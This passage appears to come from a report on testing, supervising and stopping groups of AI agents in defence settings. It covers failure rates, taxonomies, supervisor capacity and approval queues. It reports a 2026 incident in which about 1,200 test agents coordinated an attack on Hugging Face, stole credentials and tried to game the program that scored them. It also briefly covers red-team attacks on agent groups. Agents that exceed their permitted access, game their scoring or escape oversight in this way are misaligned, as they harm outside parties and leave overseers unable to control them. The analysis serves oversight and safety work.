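An assurance case consists of a claim that a system is acceptable, the evidence for that claim, and the argument linking the two. Richard and colleagues conclude that, for agents, the argument is the weakest of the three. A ministry might claim that its planning group does not produce contradictory plans, and cite 200 exercises without a contradiction. Even if that record is accurate, it supports the claim about real operations only if the messages, memories and opponents there resemble those in the exercises. The eight assumptions are the usual reasons for thinking they do.

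Classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems the study identifies, and formal documents leave out much of what experienced testers do. The researchers chose interviewees from their own contacts. They ran no experiments, so they inferred how agents affect each method from descriptions of the agents and the methods. The study is therefore more useful as a list of questions for a test team than as evidence about any particular system.

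### Claims narrow enough to support

Richard and colleagues find that the public record does not support a broad claim such as "the planning group is safe". They propose ten narrower claims that testers could support if the methods mature. One is that the group is fit for a stated task under stated conditions, which they call a mission envelope. Another is that testers can recognise a bad course of action even when the final answer looks right, as when an agent names the correct ship after opening a file it had no permission to read. A third is that software checks the most serious actions before they happen.

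Three of the claims concern change over time: testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation, find its cause and correct it. The other four concern the group. Testers have to confirm that their findings about single members hold for the group, observe the messages between agents, trace errors to their source, and detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group. The study does not cover whether a person can supervise the agents, a question that needs experiments with people.

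A supportable claim for the planners might read: "When these three agents, on this version of the model, plan resupply for up to six ships with working satellite links, fewer than 1 in 100 of their combined plans contain a contradiction." An opponent can use the claim to look for situations it doesn't cover, but the commander can also use it to identify those situations when deciding where to use the group.

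### Setting the envelope and counting runs

The idea of an envelope comes partly from automated driving, where developers state the roads, speeds and weather a car can handle and then test scenarios within that range. A battlefield is harder to describe because an opponent tries to create conditions that nobody listed. The office can still list the number of ships, the state of the links, the sources available and the kinds of deception it has considered, then draw test scenarios from the full range of those conditions, including the extremes.

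The tester also repeats a scenario with the model version, settings, tools and starting memory unchanged. If 20 runs produce 14 plans through a northern port and six through a southern one, both routes may be acceptable, but the tester now knows the normal spread. If 20 runs a month later all use the southern port, something has probably changed.

Runs without failure are weaker evidence than they seem. If the group fails with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 successful runs, the largest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

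(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The office can therefore say only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 per cent. A group that makes 50 plans a day could still produce 15 contradictory ones a month. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick estimate of the limit. The last column of the table is based on runs of 45 seconds each, done one after another.

| Runs, all successful | Failure rate probably below | Computing time |
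|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 23 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 3.8 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.6 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 16 days |

These limits hold only if the runs are independent and drawn from the situations the claim covers. If the 300 runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated ten times, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the scenario, the evidence is closer to that from 30 independent runs and the limit is closer to 9.5 per cent. The tester also has to reset the agents' memories between runs, or an early mistake may affect all the later ones.

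The records must also cover activity in which the fault could occur. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a search for one type of fault that arises when agents use shared data at the same time. The search found none in 600 recorded runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.61 per cent on the fault rate in such runs. But the records mainly contained conversations and tool use, not the shared data in which these faults occur. The result is therefore little evidence about the fault rate in, for example, a logistics group whose agents all edit one stock list.

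Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a failure rate measured in simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. If no failures occur, the measured rate is zero and multiplying it changes nothing, so the tester should multiply the upper limit on the failure rate instead. With a factor of five, a limit of 1 per cent becomes 5 per cent. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm a bad plan could do and on how often the present staff makes the same mistake. The office should measure the staff's rate on the same scenarios.

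### Twenty agents, 1,140 triples

The number of combinations grows much faster than the group. Twenty agents form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 groups of three. Testing each pair 300 times would take 57,000 runs, or about 30 days at 45 seconds per run. Doing the same for each group of three would take 342,000 runs, or almost six months.

Testing every pair is not enough either. Suppose the three planners share ten transport aircraft. The sustainment plan needs five, the strike plan four and the collection plan four. Any two plans fit within the ten, but all three together need 13.

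Testers therefore run the whole group and choose carefully which conditions to vary. If a group has ten settings with two options each, there are 1,024 possible versions, but six well-chosen versions are enough to include every combination of options for any two settings. This method, combinatorial testing, works when faults depend on only a few settings at once. Richard and colleagues caution that nobody has established that this is true for groups of agents. The failure in the aircraft example requires three plans, so testers should add scenarios in which all the agents compete for the same scarce resource.

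### Telling a better arrangement from noise

One setting to vary is how the agents are arranged. Richard and colleagues cite research in which the choice of framework, the software that connects the agents, affected results about as much as the choice of model. A test could follow the approach of Kim and colleagues, who compared single agents with four kinds of group.

Different arrangements also fail in different ways. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one case in which agents that criticised each other's forecasts suppressed a correct minority view, and another in which agents working in sequence gave a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. These are single cases, but they suggest looking for suppressed minority views in groups that debate and unchecked evidence in groups that work in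 sequence.

Before choosing the arrangement with the best score, a tester has to know how much scores vary when nothing relevant has changed. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) examined this in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* after trying to compare ways for agents to learn from each other's failed attempts. In one design, the agents shared nothing. A second gave each agent a summary of earlier failures, and a third added a warning when an agent repeated a failed step. All three used Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop.

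On the first attempt at each task there were no failures to share, so the designs should have performed about equally. Yet the summary design beat the warning design by 18 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. When Kaliyev and Maryanskyy repeated the whole comparison, the summary design was 3 points behind. The cleanest comparison, between sharing nothing and attaching warnings, gave gaps of 10 and 0 points in the two runs. The combined gap was 5 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −2 to 12.

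Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared ten published gains from coordination with these figures, and seven were below 12 points. Richard and colleagues repeat the resulting claim that seven of ten recent designs report gains below run-to-run noise, but that wording is too strong. The ten gains come from eight papers that used other models, tasks and measures, and Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call their comparison "not a verdict". The noise also varied. The gaps were about zero on airline tasks and ranged from 3 to 20 points with a stronger model, though both checks used only 30 tasks. The 12-point limit would also shrink with more tasks, so a 5-point gain in a large study could be real.

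The finding is still a good reason to distrust a small gain that nobody has repeated. The next table gives the researchers' estimates of how many tasks are needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gain when the weaker design succeeds half the time.

| True gain | Tasks for each design, different tasks | Tasks for each design, same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,565 | 1,003 |
| 10 points | 388 | 249 |
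| 20 points | 93 | 61 |

An office with 100 past cases can therefore detect a gain of about 20 points, but would probably miss a gain of 5. It should first run one design twice to see how much the two scores differ. The auction's lead over the commander in the perimeter-defence simulation is better supported than most, because the interval for the difference excluded zero.

### Two lists of failures

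A score measures how often the group fails but doesn't show how. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a list of 14 failure modes by studying 150 traces closely. They then labelled more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks. Human experts who used the list agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

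Meiklejohn (2026) reports in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* that the frameworks failed on between 41 and 87 per cent of tasks, and gives each mode's share of the failures. The table rounds those shares and adds an invented defence example for each mode.

| Stage | Failure mode | Share | Defence example |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeys the task | 12% | Asked for undeclared ships, an agent lists every ship in port |
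| System design | Disobeys its role | 2% | The agent that reads shipping records starts directing drones |
| System design | Repeats steps | 16% | An agent queries the same arrivals list again and again |
| System design | Loses the conversation history | 3% | A planner forgets that a bridge is down |
| System design | Does not know when to stop | 12% | Agents keep refining a plan after the convoy has left |
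| Between agents | Restarts the conversation | 2% | Halfway through a plan, the group begins again |
| Between agents | Fails to ask for clarification | 7% | Told to watch "the port", an agent picks one of two |
| Between agents | Drifts from the task | 7% | Agents tracking a launcher start surveying local roads |
| Between agents | Withholds information | 1% | The radio agent leaves out a call that points to site Y |
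| Between agents | Ignores another agent's input | 2% | The strike agent counts on fuel that another agent has reported missing |
| Between agents | Acts against its own reasoning | 13% | An agent judges an alert harmless but isolates the laptop |
| Checking | Stops too early | 6% | The group reports after checking 30 of 40 ports |
| Checking | Does not check, or checks only part | 8% | No agent compares the three plans' timetables |
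| Checking | Checks incorrectly | 9% | An agent confirms a ship against the wrong register entry |

The shares are a poor guide to how testers should divide their effort. Withheld information caused only 1 per cent of these failures, but it was the main problem in the HiddenBench tests. A group whose files are divided among its agents needs many more tests for withheld information than a 1 per cent share would suggest.

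The list of 14 modes also has gaps. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares it with failures that developers reported on the software site GitHub, and 63 per cent of those failures were of types not on the list. The paper's own, longer list covers all 14 modes but makes fewer distinctions about coordination between agents. A tester can use the 14 modes to check the agents' conversations and a separate list to check the surrounding software.

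Reid and colleagues describe six failure modes that arise mainly from interaction between agents. They drew the six from research and illustrated them with invented business cases, so they did not measure what share of failures each mode accounts for. Their list covers agents under one organisation's control, and they rate most of the six as a greater danger in decentralised groups.

| Failure mode | What happens | Defence example |
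|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent's odd mistake becomes the basis for the others' work | An agent reads 10.5 tonnes as 105, and the next books ten times too many trucks |
| Communication failure | Agents understand a message differently | An engineering agent calls a damaged bridge "stable", and a convoy agent sends tanks over it |
| Monoculture collapse | Similar models share a weakness | Every drone mistakes the same disguised intruder for a bird |
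| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce an error by agreeing with it | Three analysts adopt the first one's claim about site X |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent misjudges what others know or will do | The satellite agent does not report a ship because it assumes the radio agent knows |
| Mixed motives | Agents pursue goals that conflict | One agent hoards spare parts while another delays orders to save money |

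People can't read thousands of traces, so testers often use another language model to label the failures. Cemri and colleagues built such a labeller, which reached 0.77 on the same agreement scale. Richard and colleagues warn that the verdicts of these models can change when someone rewords the instructions. In one experiment they cite, altering an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. The model can sort the traces, but people should read a random sample, including runs that it passed.

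The sample of runs that testers review should include successful ones. In tests reported in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), incorrect checking appeared in 94 per cent of one model's failed runs but also in half of its successful ones. A tester who read only the failed runs would overestimate how much incorrect checking explained the failures.

### Planting faults at hand-offs

Rare failures take many runs to appear by chance, so engineers who build dependable systems have long used fault injection, deliberately introducing a known fault and watching what the system does. Richard and colleagues suggest planting faults where one agent in a group passes work to another. The tester can record a correct message and alter it to match a failure mode on the list, or replay a faulty message from an earlier run.

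Suppose testers change "site Y" to "site X" in one message in each of 100 runs. In 20 runs the receiving agent questions the change, in 30 a later agent corrects it, and in 50 the wrong site reaches the commander. The office then requires agents to attach the original record to each claim, and repeats the test. It also needs runs with no planted fault, because the group may sometimes choose the wrong site anyway. Other runs should include harmless rewordings, because a group that questions everything would be too slow to use.

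*Aegis* (2025) shows that this is possible on a large scale. Its researchers planted all 14 modes in six frameworks to produce 9,533 runs. In a check of 100 runs with three human experts, agreement on the labels for the planted faults was 0.81. The tests were civilian, so a defence office still has to write faults that fit its own work.

Agents may miss most planted falsehoods. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had private files and acted for a different person or organisation, much as allies' agents would in a coalition. Some agents repeated a calculation, but the researchers found no case of an agent going back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. The models included recent ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so using a newer model is unlikely to solve the problem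 by itself, and designers have to build source checks into the procedure.

Shekkizhar and colleagues also found that agents often contacted others only when the task named the missing document. Some reported a file as "not provided" without asking the agent that held it. A test will not reveal this weakness if the prompt lists who holds each file. The tester should not tell the agents about some of the documents they lack, and in a few runs should remove the answer from every file to see whether the agents correctly report it missing.

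An agent can also behave badly while the final result looks good. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore scored what the system's logs recorded, whether the result was correct, and how each agent behaved towards the others. In a coalition test, if an ally's agent revealed a protected source, the test would still count as a failure for that ally even if the joint assessment was correct.

A separate checking program at each hand-off can catch a missing field or an impossible date, but not a plausible falsehood in the correct format, such as naming the wrong one of two real sites. The planted faults should therefore include both kinds of error.

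### Attacking the assembled group

Planted faults resemble accidents, but an adversary keeps trying until something works. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs in 43 per cent of attempts by combining two models. When attacked separately, each model produced them less than 3 per cent of the time. The attacker chose which models to combine, so the 43 per cent figure does not predict how often a military group would fail. But the experiment shows that adding up the members' separate test results can badly understate the risk.

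The test team should attack the group from outside, through documents and sensors, and from inside, by controlling one member. It can start with the attacks by Laws and colleagues. The team has to count leaks separately from wrong answers, because a group can leak its files and still answer correctly. It should also cut links, remove members and issue conflicting orders, because all of these can happen without an attack.

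A low success rate for each attempt may give little protection. If an attack works 2 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. The test report should therefore state how many attempts the team made, how many succeeded, and how much access and time the team had. Richard and colleagues found no common public procedure for such tests, even among the leading AI companies, so two suppliers that both claim to have passed may have used very different tests.

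### Retesting when a member changes

Reid and colleagues recommend moving from simulation to an isolated test area, then to a small trial with extra supervision, and finally to full use with monitoring. If the results at one stage contradict those of the previous stage, the office should find out why before continuing. The supervised trial can hide coordination faults, because people may correct them without noticing. The office should therefore test the group with the level of supervision planned for normal use before approving wider use.

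Approval covers only the group the office tested. Adding one agent to a group of 20 creates 20 new pairs and 190 new triples, and testing the new agent alone covers none of them. A new model version, a new tool or a reworded prompt can also change how agents respond to each other. After each such change, the office has to reopen the assurance case and decide which evidence still applies.

Retesting after a change need not mean starting again. Richard and colleagues point to medical devices, where the US regulator can approve a limited range of future changes in advance. An office could likewise approve corrections to place names in advance, but require the full set of tests for a new model. Commanders' worry that testing will slow them down is reasonable when people must write new scenarios and read the traces. But repeating 300 existing runs at 45 seconds each takes under four hours of computing,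 so an urgent update seldom justifies skipping them.

A group's behaviour can change without a software update, for example because its agents remember earlier missions. One way to detect this is to keep a frozen copy of the tested group and regularly give it a sample of the inputs that the working group receives. A growing difference between their answers is a reason to investigate, though the working group may have learned something useful. The approval should also name the person accountable for the remaining uncertainty and have an expiry date, so that old test results do not count as current merely because nobody announced a change.

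Retesting also affects the choice of suppliers. Richard and colleagues recommend buying models from more than one supplier, to reduce the risk that a single flaw makes several agents fail together. But if each supplier updates its model four times a year, a group with three suppliers needs 12 rounds of tests a year, compared with four for a group with one. The office can first count the errors that the candidate models share, and pay for the extra rounds only if they share few.

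## Supervising many agents at once and stopping them

After the office approves a group of agents for use, someone still has to watch the group in service and step in when it goes wrong. One officer can probably keep track of four mapping drones, but cheap agents make groups of a hundred affordable. The office therefore has to know how many agents one person can supervise and whether that person could stop them.

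### Fan-out

Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can handle the fan-out. It depends on neglect time, which is how long an agent works acceptably without attention, and on interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to put it back on course:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly alone for ten minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out, or the number of drones one operator can handle, is 10/1 + 1 = 11. While the operator spends a minute on one drone, the other ten fly alone. After eleven minutes the operator has attended to all eleven, and the first needs attention again.

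This schedule has no slack and works only if the drones need help in turn. Suppose instead that each drone requests help at random, on average once every eleven minutes. In about 35 per cent of minutes no drone requests help, and in about 26 per cent two or more do. The operator cannot use idle minutes to handle later requests, so some drones have to wait. If three request help together, the last one waits two minutes, and at 20 metres a second it flies 2.4 kilometres in that time.

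The operator also needs time to work out what a drone has been doing. If that adds a minute to each visit, the interaction time rises to two minutes and the fan-out falls to six.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, calculated how much such delays reduce the number of simulated aircraft one operator can supervise. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV’s*, summarise the model: an aircraft may wait while the operator solves its problem, while the operator is busy with other aircraft, or because the operator was slow to respond to a new situation. Including these waits cut the predicted number of aircraft per operator by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators lost track of what was happening. The cut was still 36 per cent in a highly automated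 system where the operator dealt only with exceptions. Applied to the eleven drones, these cuts would leave about four to seven.

Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that the largest team a person can manage is always at least as big as the fan-out. This is because the formula describes an ideal average case, and real tasks vary in length and timing. The two results may differ partly because they rest on different definitions of managing. A twelfth mapping drone can still add photographs even if it sometimes circles while waiting for attention. But if a waiting agent can do harm, the office should plan with the lower numbers.

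### What people managed in tests

Measured fan-out is low when each machine needs individual attention. *Plan or not* (2014) measured the share of their time people spent on a robot in an urban search-and-rescue task while also solving puzzles. The fan-out was 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. By the formula, the first robot took up about 43 per cent of a person's time and the second about 60 per cent. Better planning helped, but not enough for one person to supervise three robots.

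*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an earlier experiment in which people assigned goals to simulated search robots, with diminishing returns beyond about eight robots. The paper's own experiments used large swarms of simple robots and found no such plateau for some tasks. A likely reason is that a person can direct a swarm as one body without attending to each member. A supplier who says that one operator can control 100 drones should therefore explain whether that person gives one order to all of them or can also notice when a single drone is about to make a mistake.

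Outside the laboratory, *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) compared robots that had a human operator with robots working alone, using 16 search-and-rescue missions adapted from the Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. According to *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), operators helped when they sent robots to cover ground better or to get through difficult terrain, but other interventions were unnecessary or made things worse. The 2026 paper also cites work in which switching between tasks increased errors and delays. An office should therefore check in its own trials whether supervisors improve the result, and which interventions help.

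Richard and colleagues cite several studies, including Bogg and Birrell (2025), to argue that oversight gets worse when one person monitors several agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure or on a cluttered display. The time available to intervene is consistently among the best predictors of how well people take over, and often matters more than their experience. Stress may add to the problem. *From One to Many* (2024) found that people's emotional arousal rose with the number of active robots and the length of the session, though arousal is not a measure of mistakes.

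Offices also have reason to leave some operator capacity unused. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo used a simulation and an experiment in which several operators supervised independent robots, and found evidence that operators may be more effective below their maximum load. Spare time is most useful when operators spend it on the right agent. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) warn in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* that failing to attend to urgent tasks in time can have catastrophic results. A display that lists requests by how soon harm could occur is therefore safer than one that lists them in order of arrival.

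### A queue of approvals

People often supervise software agents by approving their requests. Suppose 100 agents each ask for permission three times an hour, and a reviewer needs two minutes for each request. That makes 300 requests an hour, or 600 minutes of work, which fully occupies ten people. The fan-out formula gives the same answer. Each agent works alone for 18 of every 20 minutes, so one person can handle 18/2 + 1 = 10 agents.

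Ten reviewers are still too few in practice, because they can never catch up after a busy spell. The table uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and review times vary widely around two minutes.

| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Average wait for a review to begin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 11 | 91% | 82 seconds |
| 12 | 83% | 27 seconds |
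| 15 | 67% | 2 seconds |

Keeping 12 reviewers on duty at all hours takes 36 people in eight-hour shifts, before allowing for leave and sickness. Those 12 would still struggle during an attack, because requests would no longer arrive independently. If 60 agents asked about the same intrusion in one minute, the reviewers would need ten minutes to answer them, and 50 ordinary requests would arrive in that time.

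For an office short of staff, reducing the number of requests is better than shortening the reviews. At 20 seconds each, two people could handle all 300 requests, but they would hardly have time to open the records behind them. If letting the agents take easily reversed actions without approval cuts their requests to one an hour each, four reviewers can still give every request two minutes.

### When nearly every request passes

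Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it, or despite such evidence. Reliability makes the problem worse. Richard and colleagues review research showing that automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but that people pay less attention as a system becomes more dependable and cope less well when it fails. If one request in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who handles 30 an hour sees a bad one about every 33 hours, roughly once in a working week, and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare.

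An approval rate close to 100 per cent is a warning sign. Richard and colleagues point out that the rate rises both when a system gets better and when approval becomes a habit, and that a system whose recommendations almost always pass has in effect taken over the decision. No one can tell from the rate alone why it rose. If reviewers approve 99 per cent of requests, they may be catching every error when 1 per cent of requests are wrong, but they are missing at least four out of five errors when 5 per cent are wrong.

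The office can test reviewers by planting requests that it knows to be wrong, with the actions themselves disabled. If reviewers reject only 12 out of 20, they may also be missing about 40 per cent of real errors of the same kind. Review times are also useful, since a reviewer who takes four seconds to approve a request that needs two minutes to read has probably not read it. Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often operators reject recommendations and why. Neither the approval rate nor the rejection rate should be a performance target, because a supervisor who has to explain a low approval rate to an impatient commander will soon approve more.

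Asking the agent to explain its requests is a less certain remedy. In the studies that Richard and colleagues cite, information about what a system is doing tends to improve people's awareness and performance. But explanations can also increase over-reliance by making a recommendation sound more plausible. A link to the original log entry is probably more useful to a reviewer than an explanation from the agent requesting approval.

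### Army Cyber Command's daily checks

Army Cyber Command's agents, which began in an isolated test area, now work under a mix of approvals and reviews. The command's head, Lieutenant General Eubank, says each team of agents checks in with its human team every day. The humans examine the work and retrain the agents where necessary. For each task, the command asks whether the agent can do it alone or "a human should check", MeriTalk reports. The Vanguard USA adds that the command treats each agent as a new operator with basic skills and few permissions, and that people check and retrain it before moving on to the next task.

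This arrangement gives agents more freedom one task at a time, so a failure at log analysis need not put servers at risk. It keeps the people who know the network involved. It also avoids the common mistake of granting broad access on the first day and trying to narrow it after an accident.

However, a daily check is too slow to stop a fast agent. An agent that takes one action a minute takes 1,440 actions between checks. For now, the command also keeps a human in the loop for all work. If it gave agents more freedom, it would rely more on the daily check and would need automatic limits that apply between checks.

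Once an agent has been retrained or otherwise changed, its earlier results no longer fully support its permissions, so the command should test it again on at least a sample of tasks. The command has not published the results an agent must achieve to gain a permission or the errors that would lead it to lose one. Without a written rule for removing permissions, the command can easily end up gradually adding them and never taking any away.

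### The July 2026 incident

The best-documented failure to supervise a large group of agents occurred at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company ran ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found one another on a message board that agents had improvised, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

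These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. Because of errors in the test, many of the agents had impossible tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the program that scored them worked, so that they could trick it. Although no coordinator had been planned, one agent took on much of the coordination and sent hundreds of assignments.

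Most agents on the board recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Of 533 agents that had been there for at least four hours before it began, more than 90 per cent took part. Some refused, including one quoted by War on the Rocks that called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking". *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes an agent that judged another's uploads malicious and did not participate at all. These refusals did not stop the attack, and a monitoring alert led OpenAI to discover it. An office should therefore give agents a way to report such activity to a person, as well as test whether they refuse.

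OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, which makes it possible to reconstruct what the staff saw.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Testing continued |
| 27 June | An alert that responders traced to the test and a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
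| 5 July | An outage, and signs that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service | Took the service offline, added protections and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of an intrusion | Asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests the same day |
| 20 July | Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored | Linked the agents to the attack and informed Hugging Face |

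The main attack ran from 11 to 13 July without anyone at OpenAI knowing about it. Hugging Face ended it by cutting off access. OpenAI made the connection seven days later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that the company's monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

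The staff had alerts and people to read them, but they did not combine what they learned. Responders knew about a message board on 27 June. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents were unaware of the board and of the significance of the agents' communication. The staff failed in much the same way as the HiddenBench agents, which each held only some of the facts. Each observation looked minor by itself, so an on-call officer who saw only one had a plausible reason to let the test run.

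Responders on 19 July were also slow compared with the agents. They began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Finding every running copy took longer still. By 23 July OpenAI had reports that all work with that family of models had stopped, but staff then found another copy and shut it down on 29 July. To be able to stop its agents, an office needs a current list of where each one runs.

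METR's findings have limits. OpenAI set the period under investigation and supplied the records, and the three investigators spent six days on its premises. With about 1,300 long transcripts to get through, they relied on other AI agents to read them, and sometimes noticed those agents' errors only later. A military supervisor with a thousand agents would face the same difficulty during the operation itself.

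### What a frontier test says about narrow agents

The numbers from July cannot be used to predict how often a group of narrow military agents would behave this way. The main model in the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI had trained the main model to persist and to collaborate with other agents. A small agent that compares ship names has neither the skills nor the tools to break into another company. The 1,200 agents were also a small minority of the tens of thousands launched.

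The test conditions were unusual as well. OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages that led agents away from their goal. In a test it built later, models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and control software. That is the company's own figure, and a ministry that runs the same model in different software cannot assume it applies there.

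An essay in War on the Rocks argues that defence establishments should act before groups of agents enter chains of command, because agents can coordinate faster than people can oversee them and outsiders learn only what the companies disclose. Its case on timing is strong because communication between agents was visible inside OpenAI for almost two months before anyone understood its importance. Supporters of military use can reply that this happened during testing, which exists to expose dangerous behaviour, and that OpenAI disclosed it. That reply is weaker because the test harmed another company, where agents ran code on 41 servers and copied four private collections of code.

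How far the lesson applies depends on the job. Agents that defend a military network resemble those in the test because they hold cyber tools and can reach many machines. Four mapping drones are much less similar, though an office should still check whether supposedly separate agents share any service through which they could communicate. Impossible tasks are common in military work too. Cloud may hide the site a drone has to photograph, and the file an analyst agent needs may be in a closed compartment. Forlini reports that 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22 per cent. Agents therefore need permission to report that they cannot do a task, and their scoring must not penalise them for doing so.

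Training can reinforce agents' habit of exploiting their surroundings. OpenAI's agents increasingly did this during one training run when the proper tools were missing, and some earned rewards for it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An army that retrains its agents on completed missions should check how the agents completed them before counting them as successes.

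### What a stop order has to do

Stopping one member of a decentralised group may not stop the task it was doing. Suppose an officer sees that drone 2 is approaching the wrong truck and orders it to stop. When drone 2 goes silent, the others follow their rule for lost members, and drone 3 takes over the approach. The order therefore has to cancel the task for the whole group as well as halt the drone. The group should also treat a member that a person has stopped differently from one that has crashed.

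Each kind of agent also needs its own safe way to stop. An aircraft cannot safely switch off in the air, so it might return by a planned route or land. A network agent that halts halfway through changing a firewall could leave the network open, so it should restore the previous settings first. The office can test this in a drill by timing how long the last agent takes to reach its safe state after the officer's decision. It should repeat the drill with one link cut and one agent that ignores the order.

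### Authority that expires

A stop order cannot reach an agent that has lost its link, so an agent's authority should expire unless someone renews it, as with the ten-minute grants described earlier. Renewals arrive regularly while the link works. If they stop, the agent continues until its current authority expires, then takes only the safe actions it is always allowed, such as returning or holding its position. As with other limits, software outside the language model has to enforce the expiry, and no agent may renew another's authority.

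A ten-minute limit still allows a drone flying at 20 metres a second to travel 12 kilometres without supervision, so the grant should also limit the area and the number of actions.

The table shows the trade-off between unsupervised time and idle time for an invented day with five outages, lasting 2, 5, 8, 15 and 45 minutes. In this example, the agent received a renewal just before each outage.

| Authority lasts | Longest unsupervised stretch | Total unsupervised time | Total idle time |
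|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 65 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 35 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 45 minutes | 75 minutes | 0 minutes |

With a ten-minute limit, agents keep working through the three short outages, and all 40 idle minutes come from the other two. Frequent renewals make the limit more predictable, because an agent renewed only every five minutes could enter an outage with just five minutes left.

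An opponent can exploit a time limit on the agents' authority, or the lack of one, by jamming their link to human supervisors. If authority expires after ten minutes, an hour of jamming puts the group out of action for 50 minutes without destroying a drone. If it never expires, the agents operate without human supervision for the whole hour. Commanders who send agents into jammed areas can reasonably object to short limits, because they may have chosen a decentralised group for its ability to work without a link.

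A single time limit for all actions makes this conflict worse than necessary. Photographing an agreed area does little harm if the supervisor is absent, so permission for it might last an hour. Permission to isolate laptops might last ten minutes and cover a limited number of them. An irreversible action should require a working link and fresh approval. Under these limits, the drones would keep mapping during the 45-minute outage but could not start anything that a person might urgently want to stop.

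Renewal can also become a formality. If 100 agents each need a renewal every ten minutes, and a supervisor spends ten seconds on each, the renewals take 100 minutes of work per hour, which is nearly full-time work for two people. A program can send the renewals automatically, but that confirms only that the link works. An office can let the program handle the frequent renewals but have it stop unless a person examines the group's recent actions at longer intervals, say every half hour.

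## Finding what went wrong and who answers for it

When a group of agents causes harm despite the limits on it, investigators have to establish what caused the outcome and who is answerable for it. These can be different. If a helicopter crashes because a gear cracked, the gear is the cause, but the manager who cancelled its inspection may have to answer for the deaths. An agent can cause a wrongful strike in the same sense that the gear caused the crash, but it cannot stand trial, pay compensation or resign.

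### What a trace has to hold

Many systems record only what each agent wrote, which is often too little to trace a failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, analysed 184 failures recorded this way and found that in at least 21 per cent of them, developers could not reliably tell which agent or step was at fault. They then built TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failures with complete records. Each record describes the task, the system's design, and the agents' standing instructions and tools. For every step, it also includes the agent's full input, its output and its exchanges with tools. The software they tested identified the faulty step in 30 per cent of cases when given these records, compared with 17 per cent when given only the outputs.

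A military investigator needs more, because authority and secrecy also affect what agents do. The trace should show:

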